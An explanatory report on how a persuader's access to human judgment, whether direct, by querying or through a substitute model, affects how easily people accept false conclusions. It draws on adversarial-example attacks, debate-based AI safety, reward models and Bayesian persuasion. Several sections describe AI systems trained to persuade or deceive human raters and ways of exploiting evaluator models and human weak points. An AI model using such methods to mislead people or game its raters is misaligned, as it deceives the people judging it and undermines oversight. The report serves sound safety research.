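# How a persuader's access to human judgment affects how easily people can be misled

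## What a persuader can know about the person judging

A persuader is a person or system that picks arguments to get a conclusion accepted, whether or not it is true. The judge is the person who reads the argument and accepts or rejects the conclusion. How often a persuader can get a judge to accept a false conclusion depends on the persuader's skill, the judge's care, and how much the persuader knows about how that judge responds.

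Security researchers have closely studied how an attacker's access to a machine affects how easily it can be fooled. An image classifier is easy to fool for someone who can inspect its insides and much harder for someone who can only send it pictures. Someone who has to practise on a copy can't fool the original reliably. Whether something similar holds for people now matters in practice, because AI companies train language models on large collections of human ratings, and a system trained on enough ratings might contain a usable model of how people judge.

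### Attacks on classifiers

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model go wrong. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but answers "gibbon" after an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise. The change to each pixel is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel's range, so a person sees the same panda. The pattern works because the attacker has fitted it to the network's parameters. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues flipped such patterns upside down before adding them to images. The amount of noise was unchanged, but the flipped patterns altered the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

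An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and parameters of the network. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label y, and let θ stand for the parameters. Calculus then gives the gradient of L with respect to the picture x, which says for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker increases the error. The one-step attack behind the gibbon moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

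x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The whole computation takes one backward pass through the network, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

An attacker who can't see the model's parameters may still have query access, also called black-box access, which means they can submit pictures and read the answers. This is enough to get a panda labeled as a gibbon. The attacker submits many copies of the panda picture with slightly different noise, sees which ones raise the "gibbon" score, and uses them to decide how to change the picture next. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of attack on InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, with a random wrong label as the target for each picture. When the classifier returned a score for every label, they succeeded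 on 99.2% of pictures with a median of 11,550 queries. When it returned only its top label and that label's score, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. When it returned only the label and no score, they succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample, with a median of about 2.7 million queries. One commercial classifier charged $2.40 per thousand queries, so a million queries would cost about $2,400.

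The remaining route is to practise on a substitute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker sends the target a set of synthetic pictures, records the labels it returns, and trains a local network on those pairs until it approximates the target's decisions. The attacker has white-box access to this copy, so they can use it to compute adversarial noise, as in the panda example, and then submit the altered picture to the real target. If the picture fools the target too, the attack is said to transfer.

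Pictures built to fool a substitute network often don't fool the real target. Ilyas and colleagues note that they can fail especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and that the original panda picture has only a limited ability to fool networks other than its own. Elsayed and colleagues improved the odds by optimising each picture against ten networks at once. The pictures then fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the images. Building the substitute can also be hard. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), only a handful of companies could build one for a target as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

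### The same scheme with a person as the target

The probability that person h accepts the conclusion of argument x is denoted a(x, h). The three kinds of access are three ways a persuader can learn about a.

White-box access would mean that the persuader can compute a(x, h) for any argument without showing it to h. Text has no smooth gradient, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but the persuader would not need one. They could score every rewording and every change of order or tone, and keep the best. A predictor that always returned the right number would be enough, even without any knowledge of neurons. Nobody has such a predictor for any person, so the practical question is how accurate an approximation can get.

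Query access means showing x to h and seeing whether h accepts. Like the label-only attacker who needed 2.7 million queries, the persuader gets only a yes or no each time, but may need far fewer queries. The attacker was adjusting hundreds of thousands of pixel values, while the persuader starts with fluent arguments and may only have to choose among fifty of them.

Practice on a substitute means training an evaluator model to predict how judges will respond, using records of how people responded to earlier arguments. The model's prediction is written â(x, h). The persuader has full white-box access to â, however inaccurate it is. When the records are human ratings or comparisons and a developer uses the predictor to train or steer a language model, the predictor is called a reward model. The claim that such a system holds a near white-box model of human judgment assumes that â stays close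 to a even for the arguments a persuader would find by searching, which may look little like those in the records.

Two quantities are needed to say how well any of this works. Exploitability is how far a persuader with a given kind of access and a given budget of queries, money or time can raise the rate at which judges accept false conclusions. If x₀ is an ordinary argument for a false conclusion and x* is the argument that the persuader ends up with, then

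exploitability = average of a(x*, h) − a(x₀, h), over judges and false conclusions

The transfer gap is the effect on the evaluator model minus the effect on real people:

transfer gap = average of [â(x*, h) − â(x₀, h)] − [a(x*, h) − a(x₀, h)]

A large transfer gap does not prove that people are safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40% of readers accept the ordinary argument, and the evaluator model also predicts 40%. The persuader then finds an argument for which the model predicts 70%, and 48% of real readers accept it. Exploitability is 8 percentage points (pp), the rise in real acceptance, and the transfer gap is 22 pp, the difference between predicted and real acceptance. If the model had predicted 95% and 65% of readers had accepted, the transfer gap would have grown to 30 pp and exploitability to 25 pp.

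People differ from classifiers in several ways that matter for these numbers:

- Nobody can read a gradient off a person. Elsayed and colleagues faced this problem with vision, and got round it by building images on networks and testing whether they also misled people who saw them for a fraction of a second.
- A person's answers are noisy. The same reader might accept an argument on Monday and reject it on Thursday. To tell a wording that 55% of readers accept from one that 50% accept, at conventional levels of statistical confidence, a persuader needs roughly 1,560 readers for each wording.
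- A persuader can rarely ask one person the same thing twice, because the first reading changes the reader. Ilyas and colleagues could submit thousands of variants of one picture to a classifier that stayed exactly as it was. A persuader who wants to test fifty wordings has to test them on other people, and then hope that the winner works on this one. For a single reader, then, most of what looks like query access is really practice on substitutes, and the substitutes are other human beings.
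- People learn. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, reviewed research on people who take advice from AI systems and concluded that a few conspicuous errors can make users stop relying on the system, at which point an attacker who works through it loses all influence. The same process can help the attacker. After a run of accurate advice users relax their checks, and in the simulations of Fan and colleagues a few well-timed attacks could do more than frequent ones. Those results concern attacks on an adviser, and the human behaviour in them is simulated.
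- People stop reading, look things up and ask a friend. A classifier has to answer whatever arrives.

Most of these differences make the persuader's job harder, but one makes it easier. The panda attack can only make changes too small to see, whereas a persuader can rewrite the whole argument, change the subject or appeal to a different fear.

### Approval, belief change and false acceptance

So far a(x, h) has stood for acceptance, but persuaders do not always optimise it, and researchers do not always measure it. Approval is how much the judge likes a text, shown by a rating or a choice between two texts. Belief change is how much the judge's stated agreement with a claim shifts from before persuasion to after, compared with a control group. False acceptance is the judge accepting a false conclusion.

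Someone who wrongly believes that a certain supplement cures colds may give a high rating to a warm reply that agrees with them. That reply ends in false acceptance but changes no belief, because they already held this one. A blunt reply that reports the failed trials may earn a poor rating but change their belief a lot and leave them with a true conclusion. A fluent false argument, given to someone with no prior view, could earn a middling rating while producing both a large belief change and a false acceptance. So a persuader could do well on any one of these measures while doing badly on another. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried about replies like the warm one. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If a system opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, that belief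 may be very hard to dislodge.

The measures also need different data. Approval is easy to record, and companies hold a great deal of it. Measuring belief change requires a controlled trial. Measuring false acceptance requires questions whose answers the researcher knows and the judge doesn't. These are hard to find for the subjects where persuasion matters most, since contested political claims seldom have an established answer. Elsayed and colleagues had the same difficulty with pictures. They treated the label people gave the clean image as the truth, and warned that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time to look will need a better standard than human labelling.

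An evaluator model trained on ratings is therefore primarily a model of what people like. It may also predict the other two measures, but that needs separate evidence. Likewise, a trial in which an AI system changes people's opinions is weak evidence of how easily it could mislead them, unless some of the claims were false.

### The human rater as a target

The debate paper by Irving and colleagues is an early discussion of human raters as something a system might attack. In their proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training pushes each system to maximise its chance of winning. They admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They hoped the opponent would prevent this, since honesty is the best strategy if lies are harder to tell than to refute. In a section on "security vulnerabilities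 in the human", they also considered whether a strong enough system could talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this and suggested keeping statements short so that the opponent has time to point out the attempt.

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also proposed in the same paper training an evaluator model to predict the human verdict and judge most debates. They would check the model by showing the same debate to it and to a person. This check comes close to measuring the transfer gap, but it would fall short if it used ordinary debates, because a large gap is most likely on the arguments that training has selected for their success with the model.

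Their one experiment replaced the person with a small classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players who could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They planned each move by simulating thousands of games with the judge, which in the terms above is free and noiseless query access. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time with the debate. The successful lies clustered on a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels were more scattered. This is what one would expect from a liar who can search for a judge's weak points. The experiment had no condition in which the liar played alone, so it does not measure exploitability without an opponent.

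The idea is older than 2018. Irving and colleagues credit the worry about text to a 2002 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. By 2016 alignment researchers were also arguing that optimising hard for a person's approval would tend to find the inputs on which that person judges badly, and that a model trained to imitate the person would inherit the same weaknesses. The debate paper added a concrete training scheme with a human judge. Later in 2018, the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* listed as an open question whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are. There is still little research on this. Fan and colleagues filtered a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 by keyword and text similarity, checked the results by hand, and found nine that dealt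 meaningfully with human factors. A filter like this will miss some papers, but probably not hundreds.

### Two questions and four cases

A persuader's abilities depend mostly on two unknowns. The first is whether systems trained on large amounts of approval data have a near white-box model of human judgment, which would make practising on the model almost as good as practising on the person. The second is whether an argument that persuades some people also persuades others. Image classifiers offer a partial parallel to the second question, since a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool another, but networks trained on the same photographs may resemble each other more than people do.

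The second question also matters for defending against misleading arguments. As one remedy for belief bias, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. A vote helps if a misleading argument fools one judge in five, but if it fools four in five, a vote makes the wrong answer more likely than relying on a single judge would.

In the table, a good evaluator model has a small transfer gap on the arguments a persuader would actually select. High transfer means that an argument that works on one group of people works about as well on another.

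| Evaluator model | Transfer across people | What it would mean for exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Good | High | The persuader can search in private, at the cost of computing alone, and use one argument on everybody. Exploitability is limited mainly by how strong a false argument can get and by how much people check. |
| Good | Low | The model has to predict individuals. Exploitability is high for people whose data the persuader holds, and low for strangers. |
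| Poor | High | Private practice produces arguments that disappoint in use. Live testing pays instead, because a winner found on a sample works on the rest, so exploitability grows with the size of the audience that the persuader can test on. |
| Poor | Low | Neither private practice nor a pilot audience helps much. The persuader has to learn about each reader during the conversation, and exploitability stays close to what an ordinary argument achieves. |

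The same persuader can fall in different rows depending on the goal. A model trained on ratings might be good at predicting what people will approve of but poor at predicting when they will accept a false claim. Arguments about health could also transfer between people more readily than arguments about politics.

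## What knowledge of the judge is worth in theory

Researchers have worked out fairly exactly how much each kind of access to a classifier helps an attacker. Some of those results also apply to people, because they depend only on how much an attacker can learn from one answer. Measuring the value of access to human judges also requires sample-size statistics, which show how many answers a persuader needs to collect, and an economic model of persuasion in which the judge reasons perfectly.

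### What one query teaches

The gradient that a white-box attacker computes in one pass has an entry for each of the d values that make up a picture. An attacker who can only query has to estimate those entries, and the simplest way is to raise one pixel value by a small amount δ, ask for the new loss, and divide:

i-th entry of the gradient ≈ [L(x + δ·eᵢ) − L(x)] / δ

Here eᵢ is a change to the i-th value alone. Each entry of the gradient takes one query, and the unchanged picture takes one more. InceptionV3 takes pictures with 268,203 values, so *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives 268,204 as the number of queries needed for a single gradient.

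The random-noise query attack described earlier does better, because it changes all the values at once, but the number of queries it needs still grows with d. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied the general problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function from noisy measurements. After k steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k with gradients and √(d/k) with pairs of function values, so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with gradients and d/ε² with pairs. The extra factor of d arises because one pair of values reveals the slope in only one of d directions. They also proved that no method using only function values can improve on the rate for function values by more than a factor logarithmic in d.

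Real attacks need less than this, because an attacker only has to push a picture over a decision boundary and can do that with a rough gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, an attacker who knew the gradient's sign for a random 20% of the pixel values, and guessed the rest, still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of pictures with one step. The paper also proves that the best earlier query attack was close to optimal for someone who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Its own attack does better by using the knowledge that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. This cut the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture.

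For a persuader, d is the number of independent ways of varying an argument that make a difference to the reader. Nobody knows that number, but it is presumably far below 268,203. General knowledge about people serves the same purpose as the knowledge about neighbouring pixels. A persuader who already knows which kinds of evidence readers find convincing doesn't have to test arguments on readers to find out.

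Two details of these attacks are hard to apply to people. First, the paired measurements in Duchi's method share their noise, since both come from the same random sample. The human equivalent is one reader judging two wordings in the same mood, with the first reading having no effect on the second. Second, an attacker may receive only a label, without a score. In their label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues had to make their own score by adding random noise to the picture many times and averaging the results for the wanted label. A persuader who shows one argument to many readers and counts acceptances does the same thing, and also needs many trials to get each score.

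### What a substitute saves

An attacker who trains a substitute queries the target only during training and can then attack any number of pictures, whereas attacking the target directly takes new queries for each picture.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* shows how few queries an attacker can need to build a useful substitute for a judge. The target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained on about 50,000 images. The attackers drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and expanded them in six rounds to 6,400 synthetic images, which the target labelled. The substitute they trained on these got only 67% of test digits right, against about 95% for the target, but 78.72% of the altered digits they made with it fooled the target. A second substitute, which started from 150 standard test images, reached 84.24%. With 800 queries,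 the same approach had success rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

Attacks are easy under these conditions because the pictures are simple, any wrong label counts as a success, and the noise is fairly strong, though people can still read the digits. But a substitute that predicts the target poorly overall can be good enough to attack it. With traffic signs, attacks made with a substitute that was right on 60% of pictures transferred as well as those made with substitutes that were right on 71%. So an evaluator model's overall accuracy, whether high or low, isn't enough to tell how useful the model is to a persuader.

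The choice of queries mattered more. A substitute trained on random noise learned nothing useful, so the attackers had to find the directions in which its output was changing and query the target on pictures there. Approval data come from ordinary use, and nobody chose them to show where a person's judgement flips. Their volume might make up for this, but that needs measuring.

A substitute doesn't have to work the way its target does. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could both stand in for every type of classifier tested except decision trees. This is some reason to think a language model could stand in for a person, though all the study's classifiers learned the same task from similar data.

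### Why attacks transfer

Some simple geometry explains part of it. Let g be the target's gradient and ĝ the substitute's, and suppose the attacker moves the picture a small distance ε along ĝ. To a first approximation,

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · |g| · cos φ

where |g| is the size of the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access would get ε · |g|. So cos φ is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the move to a substitute, and at an angle of 60° it is one half. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identified both factors, the target's sensitivity and the alignment of the gradients, and added a third: how much the substitute's loss varies with the data it happened to train on. An attack on an erratic substitute tends to exploit an accident of its training. Simpler substitutes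 vary less, and in their tests on digits, faces and Android malware they usually made better practice targets.

This does not explain why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients. The leading explanation is that they learn the same features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the right label, and as non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness, so classifiers learn both robust and non-robust features. Any two classifiers trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same non-robust features, and noise that flips those features for one will flip them for the other.

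In the paper's main experiment, the researchers added faint noise to photographs, say of a dog, until a standard classifier answered "cat", and then labelled them "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. They trained a fresh network on these pictures only and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the false labels were random, where guessing would give 10%. So the noise must have carried real information about cats. They then trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with a sixth. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that attacks on the sixth fooled most often. This is good evidence that attacks on one network also fool others because the networks share fragile cues. It doesn't rule out other causes, and the researchers acknowledge that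 some adversarial examples do not exploit such cues.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that the best model for an attacker to build on depends on the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended models raised the error of undefended targets to 77% on average, compared with 27% for attacks built on a typical defended model. Against defended targets, the defended substitute did better, raising error to 21% compared with 15%. Earlier papers had favored robust models, which are trained to resist small changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks built on a robust classifier transfer better than attacks built on a standard one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) explains a similar result by saying that robust models rely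 on more meaningful parts of the image, whereas noise built on a standard model is specific to that model. The 2021 result probably holds for mildly robust sources, since that paper also found that transfer declines again as robustness increases further.

Transfer therefore depends on the match between substitute and target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the relevant kind of match varies with the attack. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, and shared training data mattered more for another. The paper also warns that a failed transfer may only mean that the attacker practised on the wrong model.

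People plausibly rely on fragile cues too. In everyday life, a confident, detailed and well-organised explanation is more likely to be right than a vague one, because people who know a subject can usually explain it. But a persuader can easily fake this cue. If most people learned it from similar experience, an argument that exploits it should work on most of them. This is only an analogy, because the classifier results concern changes too small for people to notice, while a persuader's changes are usually easy to see.

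### What the judge gives away

A defender can also leak information. Fenaux and colleagues compared a game in which the attacker knows whether the target has a defence with one in which the attacker doesn't. In 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, telling the attacker lowered the defender's accuracy by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. That loss is small, but the attacker learned only whether a defence existed. When the attacker could pick the best of the nine attacks, disclosure lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on one dataset and did not lower it on the other.

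*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a classifier that can answer "not sure". Imagine a fraud filter that approves transactions below a secret risk threshold and may send 30% of ordinary traffic to manual review. If it reviews the transactions closest to the threshold, a fraudster who already knows the threshold can't get anything near it approved. But this helps a fraudster who is still searching for the threshold, because each review shows that the threshold is close. In the worst case, finding the boundary takes on the order of d/ε queries when the filter picks reviews at random and only d·log(1/ε) when it reviews borderline cases, where d measures how flexible the classifier is and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. The gap disappears in some common cases, such as linear classifiers on well-behaved data,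 because the approve-or-reject labels alone already locate the boundary quickly.

Gaikwad also tested attackers who received, with each label, the nearest input that would have got the opposite answer. They needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published attack that used labels alone. Human readers often give this kind of answer. A persuader who hears "I'd believe it if you could show me it worked in children" learns that the reader is close to agreeing and what would move them. A persuader in conversation can therefore learn much more from each answer than in the yes-or-no model of query access.

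### The price of a human answer

A persuader who only publishes messages and counts responses pays full price. Suppose readers state their agreement with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, so that one point is 1 pp, and the persuader wants to know which of two messages moves them more. The standard formula for the number of readers per message is

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of readers' answers, Δ is the difference to detect, z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With σ = 20 and Δ = 2 points, n is about 1,570. If readers only answer yes or no and about half say yes, then σ² = 0.25, Δ = 0.02, and n is about 9,800. A coarser answer costs six times as many people. Halving Δ multiplies either number by four.

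If each reader cost a dollar, one comparison on the 0–100 scale would cost about $3,100. The same money would have bought more than a million queries to the commercial classifier that charged $2.40 per thousand. Testing fifty messages to the same standard would take about 78,500 readers.

The persuader can reduce the number of readers needed. Asking readers for their view beforehand makes it possible to remove the variation that existed before they read the message. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, n falls by 64%, to about 565. The persuader can also check results as they come in and stop early. With the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, a one-sided version of the same comparison stops after an average of roughly 580 readers per message if the two messages are equally good, and roughly 980 if they differ by 2 points.

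When there are many messages to test, dropping the bad ones early saves the most readers, because the number needed to rule out a message falls with the square of its distance from the best. Suppose that among fifty messages, ten are 2 points behind the best, twenty are 4 points behind and nineteen are 6 points behind. The best message and its ten closest rivals need 1,570 readers each, the middle group about 390 each, and the weakest about 170 each. The total is about 28,400 readers, 64% fewer than if every message were tested equally, but still a lot to find a message that is 2 points better than the next one. The estimate is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the risk of dropping the best message by bad luck in one of many comparisons.

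### Choosing the best of k

A persuader with an evaluator model can do most of the search for a persuasive message without testing candidates on readers. In best-of-k selection, which researchers have used in trials with real audiences, the persuader generates k candidate messages and sends the one the model scores highest.

The expected gain is easy to derive if scores and true effects are jointly normal. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and ρ the correlation between score and true effect. A candidate whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected true effect ρ·τ·s above average. The highest of k scores is on average m_k standard deviations above the mean, where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. So

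expected gain over an average candidate = ρ · τ · m_k

This is the transfer formula in a different setting. The correlation ρ takes the place of cos φ, the spread τ takes the place of the target's sensitivity, and m_k measures how hard the persuader searches. With τ = 2 pp:

| Candidates k | m_k | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect model | Readers needed for an equally accurate pilot (ρ = 0.5) |
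|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.63 pp | 3.26 pp | 400 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.87 pp | 3.73 pp | 670 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 pp | 6.48 pp | 33,000 |

The last column gives the number of readers per candidate that the model can replace. A pilot that shows each candidate to n readers also gives a noisy prediction of the candidate's true effect, and the correlation between the two is τ / √(τ² + σ²/n). With τ = 2 and σ = 20, this equals 0.5 when n is about 33, so such a pilot predicts as well as a model with a correlation of 0.5. Matching a model with a correlation of 0.9 takes about 430 readers per candidate. The persuader has to obtain the model only once, as with a substitute classifier, and saves those readers on every later search.

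Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain by 74%, while doubling the correlation doubles the gain. A persuader who can already generate twenty decent messages should usually spend money on a better model of the reader before generating more messages. The formula also predicts a transfer gap even when the model is working normally. If the model's scores spread as widely as the true effects, it will predict a gain of 3.73 pp from the best of twenty, but the actual gain will be 1.87 pp.

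These numbers depend on two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that the candidates are independent, but twenty rewordings from the same language model may be close to one another, which makes τ small. The second is that ρ stays the same however hard the persuader searches, even though it has to be measured on ordinary messages.

Suppose that one candidate in 500 contains a quirk that makes the model score it far above everything else, although its true effect is average. A validation study with 100 messages would miss the quirk 82% of the time and report a correlation of 0.5. With k = 20, the quirk turns up in only 4% of searches, and the expected gain falls slightly, to 1.79 pp. With k = 1,000, it turns up in 86% of searches and the expected gain drops to 0.44 pp, so the persuader would have done better by searching less. Training a language model against the evaluator is a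 more intensive search than any practical value of k, and researchers have measured this kind of decline in reward models.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

So far, this report has treated the judge as a response curve that a persuader can learn to exploit. Even a judge who reasoned perfectly would not be safe, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* with an example about a prosecutor and a judge.

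In one example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and has to report whatever it finds, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. The investigation that produces the most convictions reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, that produces 30 correct "guilty" reports and 30 false ones. A judge who sees "guilty" correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 50% and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

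The judge's beliefs are right on average, since they are 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3. The judge is also no worse off than without evidence, because 30 wrongful convictions replace 30 wrongful acquittals. But the rate at which the judge accepts a false conclusion, which is how exploitability is defined for other judges, rose from 0 to 43%. Real readers are in a worse position, because they seldom know how a persuader selected the evidence, and no rule forces the persuader to report results that don't help.

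If the judge needs probability t to convict, the highest possible conviction rate is 0.3/t, because the judge's beliefs have to average 0.3. A judge who needs 0.6 therefore convicts at most 50% of the time. Suppose the prosecutor knows that half of judges need 0.5 and half need 0.6, but can't tell which kind is in court. A design for the lenient judge gets a conviction 60% of the time from that judge and never from the strict one, who always sees too little evidence, so it averages 30%. A design for the strict judge gets 50% from both, so it is the better choice. If the prosecutor knew which judge was in court, the average would be 55%, so complete knowledge of the judge is worth 5 percentage points here.

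The prosecutor can also learn the judge's type by trying the lenient design in a case. If the report is "guilty", the verdict reveals the type, because only the lenient judge convicts on it. Each try lowers the chance of conviction by 20 pp compared with playing safe, and 40% of the time the report is "innocent" and reveals nothing. The expected total loss from learning the type is thus about 33 pp, which the prosecutor recovers after about seven more cases with the same judge. It would take longer with real people, because they answer inconsistently.

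*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) studies how hard it is to compute a persuader's best strategy when the receiver has many possible actions. The problem can be intractable even when the persuader knows all the probabilities. However, a persuader who can only draw samples of how the actions turn out can still get arbitrarily close to the best result, as long as the receiver will follow advice that is very slightly worse than the best alternative. The paper also shows that a persuader with only samples can't avoid relying on this tolerance.

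In *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Castiglioni and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the persuader knows the receiver. A new receiver arrives each round, and an adversary picks the receiver's type from a known list. Castiglioni and colleagues gave methods whose average result approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, even if the persuader sees only what each receiver did. But they proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method that runs in reasonable time each round can guarantee this in general, or even guarantee a fixed fraction of the best strategy's average result.

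The benchmark in that result is a single strategy used on everybody, which limits what a persuader can gain by learning from a stream of strangers. With equal numbers of lenient and strict judges, the best single strategy gets 50%, the same as playing safe without learning anything. Learning the mix would change the prosecutor's choice only if more than five judges in six were lenient. Only a prosecutor who knows before the case begins which judge is sitting can gain the extra 5 percentage points.

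## Experiments that built a model of people and then exploited it

Several research groups have tried the substitute attack on people, using a model as a stand-in for the person. The experiments differed mainly in how much data the researchers had beforehand on people's responses. The earliest used no such data, only image classifiers. Later ones trained small networks on the ordinary choices of a few hundred people, then used the networks to steer other people. None of the experiments involved written arguments, so they are better evidence on whether a persuader can get a good enough model of an evaluator than on how strong a false argument can be.

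### Pictures made without human data

Elsayed and colleagues had no record of how people respond to altered pictures. They put a filter in front of each of their ten classifiers to blur pictures more towards the edges, as the eye does. This kept the attack from relying on changes too fine for a viewer to see.

Thirty-eight people then looked at a screen on which each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns. They pressed one of two buttons, for cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. They saw four kinds of picture:

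- a clean photograph
- the photograph with noise that made classifiers give the other answer, which changed colour values by up to 32 levels out of 255 and was visible on the screen
- the photograph with the same noise upside down
- a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, with slightly stronger noise that pushed classifiers towards one of the two answers

The upside-down noise shows how many errors come from poor image quality alone. Both answers are wrong for the airplane, so only the noise can lead people to favour one of them.

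People chose the answer that the noise favoured more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. When the correct answer was available, they also made more errors with the noise the right way up than upside down. This happened in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of classes they worked on. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and puts the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The same pictures usually fooled classifiers that were not used to make them, so the attack was much weaker on people than on classifiers.

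The time limit mattered a great deal because people who can look for as long as they like classify nearly every picture correctly, so a small push towards the wrong answer doesn't show up in their results. A brief glimpse also gives the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of processing to earlier ones, so it works more like a classifier that processes the picture in a single pass. Even among these hurried viewers, the airplane noise had a significant effect on quick answers but not on slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the pictures generally didn't fool unhurried people because unhurried vision may be more robust, or because it may have weaknesses of its own that can't be found using one-pass classifiers.

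Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much fainter noise, between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, perhaps of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. The photograph itself gave no reason to prefer either copy. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants chose the copy that the noise favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. With the faintest noise, they chose it 52% of the time, while a classifier not used to make the noise chose it 85.3% of the time.

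In the third of these experiments, participants answered different questions about the same pair of pictures, such as which was more like a cat and which was more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the cleaner copy. This is good evidence that the noise carries some information about cats for people as well as for machines. But the effect appeared only when people had no other basis for choosing. They made few errors when asked to name a single altered picture, even at the strongest noise level. The classifier also only weakly predicted which pictures would work best on people. Across pictures, the correlation between its bias and theirs was between 0.13 and 0.29, though random variation in the human answers probably lowered it.

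In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked the easier question of whether people can guess which wrong answer a machine gave. In one experiment, 87% of participants did better than chance on an attack that changes only 2% of the pixels near the border of a picture. Guessing a machine's mistake is different from making it oneself, and Veerabadran and colleagues cite critics who found the agreement between people and machines weak and dependent on the choice of pictures.

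### A better substitute

These effects are small, but *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) showed that how easily people can be misled through a model depends heavily on which model is used. The researchers altered photographs using an ordinary version of one network design, ResNet50, and robust versions of it, which had been trained on pictures altered to fool them. They then asked 119 online participants to sort the altered photographs into nine categories after a 200-millisecond view.

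The researchers limited each change by its straight-line distance in pixel space. Two unrelated photographs typically lie about 130 apart, and the largest change in the main tests was 30, equivalent to moving every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes of the same size made with a robust network led them to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no effect.

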